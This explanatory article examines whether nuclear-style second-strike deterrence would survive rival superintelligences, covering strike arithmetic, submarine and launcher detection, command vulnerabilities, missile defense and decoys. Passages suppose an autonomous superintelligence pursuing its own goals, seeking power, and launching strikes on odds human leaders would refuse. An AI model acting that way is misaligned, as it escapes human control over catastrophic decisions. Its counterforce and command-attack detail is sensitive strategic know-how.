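# Deterrence and second-strike stability between rival superintelligences

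## How deterrence works and what superintelligence would change

Deterrence means dissuading adversaries from an action, usually an attack, by convincing them that it would leave them worse off. Since the 1950s the word has mostly meant nuclear deterrence. The United States and the Soviet Union each built forces that could devastate the other even after a surprise attack, and they never fought a general war. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, call deterrence central to that outcome. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, say more cautiously that the peace "arguably" relied on it "in part".

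A superintelligence would be an AI system that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system exists. If two rival states each commanded one, or if two such systems pursued their own goals, each side might be able to retaliate after an attack, as nuclear rivals can. Whether that would keep the peace depends on how, and how well, nuclear deterrence worked.

### Mutually assured destruction

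A potential attacker may hold back because it expects retaliation to outweigh anything it would gain, which strategists call deterrence by punishment. It may also hold back because the attack would probably fail, for example against a deep bunker or a missile shield. This is deterrence by denial. Nuclear deterrence has relied on punishment because nobody has found a reliable way to stop a large missile attack.

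A first strike is a counterforce attack, meant to remove the rival's ability to retaliate by destroying its missiles, bombers, submarines and the command posts that direct them. Retaliation can be much cruder, because a side that has lost most of its weapons can still aim the rest at what the attacker values, above all cities and industry. This countervalue targeting takes fewer weapons. Air and Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* recounts how US defense secretary Robert McNamara's "Assured Destruction" policy of the 1960s cut the number of warheads the country needed, since cities and car factories are far easier to destroy than hardened silos.

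Second-strike capability is the ability to inflict unacceptable damage after absorbing a first strike. Mutually assured destruction exists when both sides have this capability and each recognizes that the other has it. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green write that this eventually led both superpowers to reduce the role of pre-emption in their war plans.

The attacker's choice fits on one line. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI), gives the nuclear version for comparison. Let $\pi$ be the probability that a first strike disarms the rival, $V$ the value of succeeding, $D$ the damage from retaliation if it fails, and $I$ a fixed cost of attacking. Waiting means survival and counts as zero. The attacker is indifferent when

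$$\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

and attacks only for a prize larger than $V^*$. Put $D$ at 100 and $I$ at 1, purely for illustration. If the strike is 99% likely to work, a prize of about 2 justifies it. At 90% the prize has to be about 12, at 50% it has to be 102, and at 10% it has to be 910. A secure second strike pushes $\pi$ toward zero, and then no realistic prize is big enough.

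The formula treats waiting as safe, but in a crisis it may not be. Suppose a leader thinks there is a probability $q$ that the other side will strike first and inflict a loss $L$. Waiting is then worth $-qL$ instead of zero, and the prize needed to justify an attack falls by $qL/\pi$. With $\pi$ and $q$ both at 50% and $L$ also at 100, it falls from 102 to 2. Two governments that would both prefer peace can therefore end up at war because each expects the other to attack. Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first when it fears an attack. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, uses the term first-strike stability for much the same idea. He notes that it rules out wars that neither side wanted, but not all wars.

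### Why a hidden submarine lets both sides wait

A missile silo can't move, so a rival with accurate warheads knows where to aim, and the silo's owner knows it may have to launch the missile before an incoming warhead lands. A submarine on patrol is hard to find, so its owner is under less pressure to launch early.

Nuclear-armed submarines are hard to eliminate in a first strike because they are hard to find, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization. An attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so the attacker has to rely on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another underwater. A single submarine may carry as many as 200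 warheads, so an attacker that sinks all but one could still face devastating retaliation.

So if the early-warning screen shows an attack and the data look odd, the owner can wait rather than launch, because its submarines will still be able to retaliate later. The rival can work this out too, so it has less reason to fear a panicked launch and less reason to strike first. In the formula, concealment lowers $\pi$ for the attacker and $q$ for everybody. Britain relies on submarines alone. Each carries a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country.

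None of this held evenly through the Cold War. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. In Winter-Levy's account, this advantage never came close to permitting a disarming strike, which would also have had to destroy the silos, bombers and mobile launchers at the same time. A deterrent can evidently work even when it is much more vulnerable than its owner would like.

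### Five conditions, and how far the nuclear powers met them

*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) disputed an assumption many commentators made in the late 1950s, that two sides with hydrogen bombs would deter each other more or less automatically. Wohlstetter was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US Air Force. A journalist had claimed that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the ten bombers were dispersed and each was sheltered from anything short of a direct hit, the chance of one surviving would still be on the order of one in a million. He argued that deterrence depends on the ability to strike second, and he listed six hurdles for it. A force must operate in peacetime at bearable cost and without accidents, survive the attack, receive a decision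 to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defenses, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated.

His hurdles mostly concern whether a retaliatory strike would hit its target. Deterrence also depends on what the attacker believes beforehand and what the victim knows afterwards. Together, these give five conditions: the retaliatory forces survive, retaliation hurts the attacker, the attacker believes the threat, the victim can identify the attacker, and there is time to decide.

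The superpowers made their nuclear forces survivable mainly through redundancy. The United States spread its weapons over silos, submarines and bombers; Russia and China also move missiles around on trucks. According to The Defense Post (2024), Wohlstetter's worries about American vulnerability were soon out of date because the Minuteman missile and the submarine-launched Polaris arrived from 1960 onwards. He had expected both and warned against treating either as a guarantee.

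Strategists disagreed, and still disagree, about how much damage retaliation must threaten to deter an attack. The classic academic view, as Winter-Levy summarizes it, is that destroying 90% of an arsenal is pointless if the other 10% gets through. US policy has long followed a rival school, damage limitation, which holds that there is a real difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. Stewart (1967), in *Counterforce, Damage-Limiting, and Deterrence*, another RAND paper, even rested deterrence on the enemy's belief that the United States could and would strike *first*, with a countervalue second strike in reserve. Mutually assured destruction therefore describes the situation both sides were in better than it describes their planners' aims.

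Making a rival believe the threat is harder, because retaliation restores nothing. After a nuclear attack, a leader who cares only about consequences might see no point in retaliating, and a rival can anticipate that. The threat is most believable when survival is at stake. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), gives the example of North Korea, which has 2% of China's population and a minuscule economy but is quite secure against invasion. He compares a contest between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side willing to run the higher risk can prevail over a stronger rival. The threat is less believable when the stakes are lower. As Goldstein and Salib point out, the American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because nobody would have believed a threat to use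 it there.

Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack with enough confidence to retaliate. Wohlstetter's list omits it, presumably because an American in 1958 had only one attacker in mind. Physical evidence also helps with attribution, since satellites can detect the flare of a missile launch and nuclear explosions leave residue. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, Western aircraft fitted with paper filters picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet bomb test in 1949. Some senior American officials still refused to accept the result until they saw corroborating intelligence. A missile launched from mid-ocean would be harder to attribute, since several countries now deploy missiles at sea.

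Time to decide was the condition the nuclear powers met least well. A land-based missile takes less than 30 minutes to travel between the United States and Russia. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, wanted forces that would not "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" at the first alarm. In 1983, the Soviet early-warning system, Oko, falsely reported incoming American missiles. The safeguard that worked was the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, who distrusted the system and correctly told his superiors that it had malfunctioned. Horowitz calls this the most prominent public case of a machine error almost starting a nuclear war. Nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported an attack, so "almost" is a judgement.

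Nuclear deterrence has come close to failing, so its record justifies only limited confidence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes its eventual breakdown as a statistical near-certainty. Even a small yearly risk accumulates. If deterrence had a constant 1% chance of failing each year (an illustrative figure, not an estimate), it would have about a 37% chance of lasting a century. The actual yearly risk is unknown, and states can lower it.

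### Two kinds of rival

When a government commands a superintelligence, retaliation can still kill its citizens and ruin its cities, so the old reasons for caution remain. But developers can copy a capable system as often as their hardware allows. Goldstein and Salib cite the idea of a "country of geniuses" in every data center, all available for weapons research. Military decisions may also come faster than officials can follow.

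The human case is a less useful guide to deterring an autonomous superintelligence, which pursues its own goals. Copies of the system could survive the destruction of any one site, which protects its ability to strike back but also weakens a rival's retaliation against it. Its goals may also be unfamiliar. Rendall and colleagues note that many different goals can produce the same behavior in training, so a rival might not know which losses the system would care about.

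A rival that obtains a superintelligence's code can read it and run it under test, which is impossible with a human leader. This might make promises and threats easier to check. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might aid both cooperation and coercion by enabling binding commitments. But a rival with full access to the code might still not understand it. Today's systems consist largely of learned numerical weights, and developers who have all of them still cannot reliably say what goals they encode.

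A superintelligence could also move from one category to the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that a system that must prevail over a powerful adversary has strong incentives to seek power, and that its designers have reasons to encourage this. They concede that states would train their systems to favor national interests anyway, so it is unclear how much deterrence would add to the effect.

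### Evidence about a standoff that has never happened

No one can observe deterrence between superintelligences, and the substitutes, formal theory and nuclear history, have different weaknesses. Formal theory shows what follows from given payoffs. The threshold formula is exact, but the difficulty is in finding the value of $\pi$, which mathematics alone cannot determine. Nuclear history includes decisions made under real danger, but only by a handful of states, all run by humans.

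War games with current AI models are a newer source of evidence. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models including Claude and GPT-5.2 played against each other in simulated nuclear crises. Nuclear threats rarely worked. After 268 nuclear-level actions, opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time, and 18% of the time at the threshold of tactical nuclear use. The few successes came from players who had already shown that they would follow through. These figures describe what happened after someone had made a nuclear move, so they don't measure how many moves a standing threat prevented. The players were also far from superintelligent and faced no real losses.

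Most claims about superintelligence therefore rest on argued extrapolation. Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define what a superintelligence could do, and prefers to ask what it could not do. Fearon's examples are breaking the laws of physics and predicting a general's line of attack when the general chooses it by tossing a coin in a private room. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that humans can identify such limits, and compare the attempt to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Even for existing AI, Horowitz finds it hard to make a strong empirical claim about nuclear stability, "or even a weak one".

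### Would mutual vulnerability survive?

Some writers expect AI to end second-strike deterrence. Goldstein and Salib discuss Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligent systems could locate a rival's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes that an AGI race has no credible second strike. This conclusion depends on the assumption that whoever reaches AGI first dominates everyone else in every domain. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose deterrence at an earlier stage, through the threat to sabotage a rival's AI project.

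Fearon disagrees, arguing that a state could undo the nuclear revolution only with a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defense. Either would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right in an operation that nobody can rehearse. According to the Modern War Institute essay, AI is likely to accelerate and distort deterrence but not eliminate it, because it gives better tools to the side hiding its forces as well as the side looking for them. Goldstein and Salib are undecided.

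Much of this argument concerns a state with advanced AI facing a nuclear-armed rival that may have no comparable AI. Rivalry between two superintelligences has received less attention, although the optimists' case looks stronger there because both sides would be getting better at hiding their forces.

The disagreement depends largely on pace. Winter-Levy expects dangerous windows wherever AI progress turns into military advantage faster than the threatened side adapts. Adaptation can be very slow. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the US Navy's Columbia-class missile submarine. Construction of the first boat formally began in 2020, its builders expect to finish it in 2031, and the Navy plans to keep the class in service until late in the century.

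## Finding and destroying every retaliatory force

An attacker can try to escape retaliation in three ways. It can destroy the rival's forces before they launch, cut them off from the leaders who would give the order, or shoot down whatever they do launch. Lalwani describes these options in the 80,000 Hours interview, and she and Winter-Levy doubt that AI will fully enable any of them. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats the first two as one and adds gradual coercion below the threshold of war.

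Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes the most detailed case on the other side. He thinks AI-assisted engineering could cut the cost of military hardware to about a tenth by the mid-2030s, so a country with a large AI lead could pursue all three routes at once. He imagines AI that is more like a huge, tireless engineering staff than a superintelligence, and his forecast doesn't depend on better robots.

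### The arithmetic of a clean strike

Suppose a country has $N$ separate retaliatory forces and an attacker destroys each one with probability $q$, independently of the others. (This $q$ is unrelated to the fear of attack in the earlier formula.) On average $N(1-q)$ forces survive, and the chance that none survives is $q^N$.

| Chance of destroying each force | Number of forces | Average survivors | Chance that none survives |
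|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99% | 1,000 | 10 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 99.999% | 1,000 | 0.01 | 99% |

An attacker that fails once in a thousand tries has a 63% chance of leaving at least one survivor among 1,000 forces. If a single survivor is enough to retaliate, the $\pi$ of the earlier formula is $q^N$, or about 37% here. If the attacker would lose 100 from retaliation and 1 from the attack itself, the prize must be worth about 175 for the attack to break even.

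Some of those forces are much easier to hit than others. An attacker can aim several warheads at a silo. If one warhead has a 90% chance of destroying it and the failures are independent, three warheads have a 99.9% chance. Extra warheads don't help against a submarine at an unknown position. In peacetime Russia and China also keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, so a surprise attack would face a great many fixed targets and a handful of submarines at sea, as Pimpale points out in a longer technical paper, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*

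Independence is a strong assumption, and it usually flatters the defender. A thousand missiles with the same launch software are a thousand separate problems for somebody with warheads, and one problem for somebody who has found the bug. Let $c$ be the probability that all the forces share a flaw and the attacker can exploit it. The chance of a clean strike becomes

$$c + (1-c)\,q^N$$

which never falls below $c$, however many forces the defender builds. With $c$ at 5% and $q$ at 99%, going from 100 forces to 1,000 cuts the attacker's chance from about 40% to 5%. Going from 1,000 to a million achieves almost nothing.

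If an attack has a 99% chance of destroying each of 1,000 retaliatory forces, 10 survive on average, whether the forces fail independently or together. But if they all share one fate, there is a 99% chance that none survive and a 1% chance that all do. The defender can reduce this risk by using different kinds of forces, since submarines, silos and trucks rarely fail for the same reason. A superintelligent attacker would presumably look for shared flaws first, because exploiting them would destroy the most forces for the effort. A superintelligent defender could look for the same flaws with full access to its own systems. The attacker's shots can also fail together if it makes one wrong assumption about how its sensors work.

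### Silos and mobile launchers

States have protected their missiles by hardening them and hiding them. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argued that more accurate weapons were undermining hardening and better remote sensing was undermining concealment. They wanted the United States to improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal.

According to Pimpale, a missile that typically lands within 50 meters of its target can destroy a hardened silo with a 5-kiloton warhead, and one that lands within 10 to 15 meters needs only 0.3 kilotons. Smaller warheads produce much less fallout, so accuracy also lowers a moral and political barrier to such an attack. A 1986 study estimated that fallout alone from half-megaton ground bursts on American silos would kill between 2.2 and 14.9 million people. Pimpale estimates that a strike with the smallest warheads would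 kill tens of thousands.

Threatening a rival's retaliatory force does not require a superintelligence. A secret American study in 1983 found that, on generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. In 2006 Lieber and Press modeled a surprise attack on Russian forces at low alert and counted 799 aimpoints, which would take 2,890 warheads. People have worried about the vulnerability of silos for more than forty years, and in that time no government has launched such an attack. Silos never held the whole force, and their owners might launch the missiles before the attacking warheads landed.

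The contest between hiding and finding is closer for mobile launchers. According to Pimpale, radar satellites now pass over a given area about every 30 minutes, and launchers can drive from shelter to shelter between passes. A denser constellation, built with existing technology, would close those gaps, and the United States plans to launch the first satellites of one in 2028. Winter-Levy agrees that AI is well suited to the pattern recognition needed to find launchers, and it might shrink the area an attacker has to search by orders of magnitude. Lalwani replies that defenders can use netting over roads, decoys, and short moves at night or under cloud.

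Pimpale concedes most of this. He thinks a defender could cover its patrol roads with metal mesh and opaque fabric within months, which would defeat radar and cameras. The attacker might then build satellites that detect engine exhaust seeping through the mesh, and the defender might seal and ventilate the tunnels. By then the launchers may well survive, but in expensive fixed shelters that give up most of the advantage of putting a missile on a truck. The two camps describe nearly the same sequence of moves but disagree about which side will be ahead when the attack comes.

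### Submarines

The ocean's background noise limits how well microphones can detect submarines, and better microphones can't overcome that limit. Active sonar, which sends out sound and waits for the echo, can find even a silent submarine. But Pimpale puts its range at only 50 to 100 kilometers, and it gives away the searcher's position. At 100 kilometers, one ship covers about 12,000 square miles, so searching every ten million square miles of ocean would take more than 800 ships, or about 3,300 at 50 kilometers. Magnetic detectors do worse, because a submarine's magnetic signature fades with the cube of distance, so detecting one from ten times as far away takes a thousand times the sensitivity.

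Satellites could search for submarines without knowing where to start. In some conditions, radar can detect the surface wake of a moving submarine. Lasers can detect even a stationary one within about 200 meters of the surface, though not through cloud or ice. Pimpale would add underwater drones to follow each submarine once the satellites had found it. Much of the remaining work is in software, such as separating faint signals from noise and combining sensor readings, and a superintelligence could do a lot of it quickly. It would still need the satellites and drones, and a submarine could still dive deeper or slow down to avoid detection.

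A rough position isn't enough to sink a submarine. According to Pimpale's figures, a one-megaton nuclear depth charge destroys any submarine within 2.25 miles, an area of about 16 square miles. An attacker who knew only that a submarine was within 20 miles of some point would need about 80 such bombs to be sure of destroying it. China's roughly 600 warheads would cover about 9,500 square miles if all of them were that powerful and exploded in the ocean.

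Specialists who have studied the sensors mostly do not expect them to threaten missile submarines soon. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez examined quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics. He found only one real improvement, the use of AI to process passive sonar, and considers it incremental. He sees no meaningful near-term threat to submarines that are survivable today. In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) says the same technologies can threaten missile submarines or protect them. According to Winter-Levy, Stefanick expects the submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

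Chen's *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%* reports a much more alarming estimate from a Chinese defense-industry study. But even if each submarine has only a 5% chance of escaping, an attacker may not sink them all. With eight submarines at sea and independent chances of escape, there is a 34% chance that at least one survives to retaliate.

Pimpale allows that the calmer specialists "may well be right" about technology that both sides share, but his argument concerns a country that is far ahead. He estimates that such a country could build the surveillance network in two to four years, while new submarines would take five to seven even with AI doing nearly all the design. If both sides had superintelligences of similar ability, most of the lead would disappear, but submarines would still take longer to build than the network. The defender would have to rely on quicker measures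 such as new patrol patterns, jamming and decoys.

### Command and communications

An attacker could try to stop the order to fire instead of hunting every missile. Command systems are an obvious place to look for shared flaws, since one broken link may keep many weapons from firing. *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, a paper on nuclear command, control and communications, argues that better accuracy and sensing have made arsenals, and especially these systems, less survivable.

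American submarines receive their orders by very-low-frequency radio, one of the few signals that penetrate seawater. The transmitters on land are large, fixed and easy to hit. Aircraft trailing long antennas can replace them, but Pimpale notes that the aircraft broadcast at 200 kilowatts, compared with 1.8 megawatts on land, so an attacker could jam their signals. The aircraft also no longer stay airborne in peacetime. He concludes that an attacker could delay orders to submarines, and also to mobile launchers if it destroyed the communications satellites. Silos are harder to isolate because buried cable is cheap. Past a certain number of cables, attacking the silos costs less than cutting the cables.

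The two sides disagree about whether a bomb could destroy the deepest bunkers. Winter-Levy says some are 700 meters underground, where they would probably survive a direct hit, however much tracking improves. Pimpale cites a cancelled American bomb that might have reached 480 to 850 meters, depending on the tunnels' lining. Existing designs of this kind are so heavy that only a bomber can carry them, and it would first have to get deep inland.

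A superintelligence would probably help an attacker most through cyberattacks. Goldstein and Salib, writing in Lawfare, imagine a country with AGI using "100 million Alan Turings" to attack its rival's cyber defenses. Pimpale argues that much nuclear command software is old and almost certainly has exploitable flaws, and that disconnecting it from the internet may not protect it. Stuxnet spread to computers with no internet connection. But Winter-Levy points out that states run several networks on different frequencies and software, and that parts of the command system may not be digital. Intruders usually need lasting access, and a defender who discovers them may conclude that a first strike has begun.

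Even a successful attack on a rival's command may only delay retaliation. Pimpale guesses that killing the leadership would delay a launch by about ten minutes. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* allows for a delay of minutes or hours, during which the attacker would have to destroy the remaining forces. A British submarine commander could follow the sealed letter of instructions on board without a working link to London.

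### Missile defense

Missile defenses make up for failures in the other two routes. Suppose a first strike destroys 99% of 1,000 single-warhead missiles and interceptors stop 99% of the rest. Each missile then has one chance in 10,000 of getting through, and the chance that none does is about 90%. With either layer alone, at least one missile would almost certainly get through. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls it doubtful that a first strike or missile defenses could succeed alone, but plausible that the two could succeed together.

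Present defenses are far from that standard. The United States has 44 long-range interceptors, and Pimpale gives each a 55% chance of hitting a warhead. If interceptor failures are independent, firing four at each warhead raises the chance of a hit to about 96%. All 44 would then cover 11 warheads, with a 63% chance of stopping every one. A single surviving submarine could fire several times that many warheads.

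The two sides' cost estimates are far apart. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system costing $3.5 trillion over 20 years, which might stop North Korea's missiles but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. Pimpale thinks 100,000 interceptors in orbit could cost about $20 billion. The systems are different, but Pimpale's figure also depends heavily on future prices. He assumes each interceptor weighs a metric ton, costs $100,000 to build and reaches orbit for $100 a kilogram. At the current launch price he gives, $1,600 a kilogram, launch alone would cost $160 billion. Building the interceptors would add $88 to $147 billion at the unit costs he derives from a 1988 estimate for a similar program. The total would be roughly $250 to $300 billion, still less than half of what the United States spends on defense in a year.

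Orbital geometry may limit space-based missile defense more than cost does. Interceptors in low orbit circle the Earth, so at any moment nearly all of them are too far from a given launch to stop the missile. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* puts the number needed to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile at more than 1,600, and many times that for a missile that accelerates faster. Pimpale's own calculation uses 10,000 for each missile fired from the same spot. At that rate, his 100,000 interceptors can handle ten missiles, while a submarine carries 10 to 20 and can fire about one a minute. A superintelligence might reduce the number needed by designing faster interceptors, but it couldn't keep them all above the launch site.

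The tenfold fall in cost matters most here. If an extra missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the attacker can add missiles more cheaply than the defender can stop them. Pimpale thinks AI could reverse the ratio. In his example, the interceptor's price falls a hundredfold, to $100,000, while the missile still costs $1 million. A tenfold fall would only make the two prices equal. If both sides had the same AI, both prices would fall and the old ratio would return.

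To judge how likely the tenfold fall in costs is, Pimpale looks at the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28% to 48% of their spending and administration 21% to 22%, which leaves 31% to 51% for making and operating the rockets. If AI did all the research and administration for free, costs would fall two- to threefold. To reach tenfold, the remaining costs would have to drop by two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale expects some of that drop, because parts are expensive for similar reasons. A satellite's star tracker, for example, can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. He is less sure about mass production, which relies on know-how that nobody has written down. A superintelligence with capable robots might acquire that know-how, but his evidence doesn't show whether it could.

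A shield of this size would also take years to build, in plain view of the rival. The Trump administration estimated three years for Golden Dome, its planned missile defense, and *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls that generous. Meanwhile, the rival can build more warheads, sabotage the unfinished system, or turn to nuclear torpedoes and smuggled bombs, which no missile shield would stop.

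### A strike nobody can rehearse

An attacker can test its missiles, its interceptors and some of its sensors. It can even check a submarine-tracking system quietly, by predicting when each submarine will return to port. But it can't test the whole operation against a rival that is trying to survive, because the first such test would be the war itself. Showing with 95% confidence that the operation works 99.9% of the time would take about 3,000 tests without a failure.

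An estimate of success is reliable only if the model behind it is. Suppose the model gives a 99% chance of a clean strike, but the leader thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is wrong in some important way, in which case the true figure is 20%. The overall chance is then about 91%, which raises the prize needed to justify the attack in the earlier formula from about 2 to about 11. Refining the model until it gives 99.9% would hardly change this, because the leader would still doubt the model itself.

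Lalwani imagines someone telling an American president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president might not believe it, or might believe it and still not act. Certainty about the locations would also require certainty that no countermeasure had fooled the system. Tracking Soviet submarines once gave the US Navy something close to this confidence, but the United States didn't attack. The admiral who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s said, "We could do a body count and know exactly where they were."

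Superintelligent simulation would remove some of the doubt by modeling weapons and oceans far better than current software, searching for ways the plan might fail, and correcting mistakes in human reasoning. But if the simulation leaves out a secret launcher, running it more times won't reveal the launcher. Winter-Levy makes the same point about malware. The attacker has to practice on a model of the rival's network, and the model is only as good as the attacker's knowledge of a closely guarded system. Better espionage could fill in the missing facts, but a rival superintelligence could plant false ones. Lalwani cites Edward Geist of RAND, who has argued that AI could optimize military deception enough to offset gains in surveillance. Geist also thinks some of these problems may be computationally intractable even for extremely advanced AI, though Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far.

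A government would still have to decide whether to trust its superintelligence, and officials who can't follow its reasoning may ask for a test that nobody can run. An autonomous superintelligence wouldn't need to persuade anyone. It would lack the same facts, but it might judge its own ignorance more accurately than a president could, and then act on odds that a president would refuse.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* reaches a similar conclusion about the United States and China. The essay predicts that even if the United States gets to AGI first, China's own AI industry will keep the outcome of a first strike unacceptably uncertain, and that China will use the extra time to strengthen its forces. The essay's outlook is less optimistic for Russia, which has many more warheads than China but almost no ability to compete in AI.

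## Hiding, decoys and dispersal against superintelligent detection

A defender can start responding while the attacker is still building its satellites and drones. In *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), Herbert Lin of Stanford University calls it absurd to expect nuclear states to do nothing while sensors improve. States responded to missile defenses by putting several warheads on each ballistic missile and adding devices to confuse the interceptors, and air forces countered radar by jamming it, dropping metal chaff and flying bombers low.

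Concealment weakens the signal that reaches a sensor, and movement makes even a correct sighting outdated. A truck that leaves at 40 kilometers an hour as a radar satellite passes can be up to 20 kilometers away when the next one arrives half an hour later. That leaves about 1,250 square kilometers to search, or less if the truck has to keep to roads. With a satellite every three minutes, the area shrinks to about 13 square kilometers. Decoys give the attacker more objects to check, and dispersal means that finding one force doesn't reveal where the others are.

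A defender can also deceive the software that interprets the sensor readings. According to Singer and Graham's *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (2025), Chinese troops already train to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed junk data to an opponent's AI. Defense One (2025) lists products that Chinese companies sell for this purpose, including full-size inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts, and camouflage that works against all three kinds of sensor. At sea, a navy can play recordings of a submarine through an amplified underwater speaker, Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours.

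### A hundred launchers among a hundred thousand objects

Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers among 100,000 similar-looking objects, most of them ordinary trucks. A detector catches 99% of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It misses one launcher and flags the other 99, along with 999 other objects, so only 9% of the objects it flags are launchers.

False alarms waste the attacker's weapons. China's roughly 600 warheads, for example, wouldn't cover 1,100 targets. An attacker with enough cheap drones could hit all 1,100, but any launcher its detector missed could still retaliate.

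| Launchers caught | Other objects wrongly flagged | Total flagged | Share that are launchers | Launchers missed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 1,098 | 9% | 1 |
| 99% | 0.1% | 199 | 50% | 1 |
| 99% | 0.01% | 109 | 91% | 1 |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 110 | 91% | 0.01 |

Reducing false alarms greatly reduces the resources needed for the attack but doesn't find the missing launcher. To find it, the attacker could set the detector to flag objects that look less like launchers. If the readings for launchers and trucks form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, the original detector would have to flag about 17,500 other objects to catch 99.99% of launchers.

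If the detector has a 1% false alarm rate and each shot costs $1 million, an extra decoy that it treats like any other truck costs the attacker $10,000 on average. The decoy is worth building only if it costs the defender less than that. If the attacker cuts the false alarm rate to 0.1%, the limit falls to $1,000. Ordinary trucks draw shots at the same rate as these decoys and cost the defender nothing. A decoy that fools the detector half the time costs the attacker $500,000 on average, but it probably needs an engine, a crew and convincing radio traffic.

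A superintelligent attacker would at least expect decoys. In the model from *Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (2024), decoys do the most damage to an unsuspecting player who tries to exploit an ability to force engagements.

### Geist's case for a thicker fog of war

In 1996 the US Air Force's chief of staff predicted that by 2025 it would be possible to track and target anything that moves on the Earth's surface, but mobile launchers can still hide between satellite passes. Edward Geist's *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) argues that such predictions keep failing for reasons that better computers won't remove.

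Lin, who reviewed the book, describes two obstacles to detection. First, some of the data will be wrong, because sensors are faulty or an enemy has planted false data. To decide which data to ignore, an analyst needs a theory of the enemy's behavior, and any data used to check that theory may also be false. Second, many different arrangements of forces could produce the same sensor readings. More readings rule some of them out, but the computation needed to fit all the readings together can grow faster than the available computing power, so the answer could come too late for an attacker to use.

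Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, describe how a defender might exploit both problems with a "fog of war machine", an automated planner of deceptions. One AI generates fake sensor signatures while another tries to spot them, and each improves by competing with the other. The planner can also make genuine radio traffic look false by adding artifacts typical of fakes, or produce scenes that make no sense. Çise Karadeniz's 2025 review in *Insight Turkey* of Geist's book explains a related technique, which Geist calls "engineered multistability". The defender makes every sensor reading support several reasonable interpretations, none of which the attacker can quickly confirm or refute.

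The defender can measure its own forces as often as it likes and test each disguise against a copy of the attacker's likely methods. The attacker has to train its detector on whatever examples it can collect, some of which may be fakes. Geist and Blumenthal think the defender would keep this advantage even against a superintelligent AI, because any method of combining data depends on the assumptions built into it.

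The computational argument is weaker. Lin points out that the discouraging results concern the worst possible battlefield, and real ones may be much easier. Approximate answers also take far less computing, although they can be badly wrong if their simplifying assumptions are false. A forum post, *10 quick takes about AGI*, goes further and denies that complexity theory has any practical bearing on the limits of AI, since its results mainly concern completely general solutions. An attacker only has to solve the case it faces. But the defender partly controls what that case is, and a superintelligent defender would look for arrangements that are hard to solve. Cryptographers already do this with numbers, but nobody knows whether the same approach works with trucks.

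### Combining sensors

A disguise that works against a camera may not work against radar. Suppose the attacker has three sensors, each as good as the detector in the example, and strikes whatever at least two of them flag. If the sensors' errors are independent, the attacker finds 99.97% of the launchers and wrongly flags about 30 other objects. The chance that it finds every launcher rises from 37% to 97%.

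But voting doesn't help against a launcher in a tunnel that blocks all three sensors. If one launcher in a hundred is hidden this way, on average one of the 100 still escapes. So a disguise is worth much more if it works against several sensors, as the Chinese camouflage is supposed to. A decoy that passes three tests also costs more than one that passes one, so combining sensors helps the attacker even when it doesn't expose every fake.

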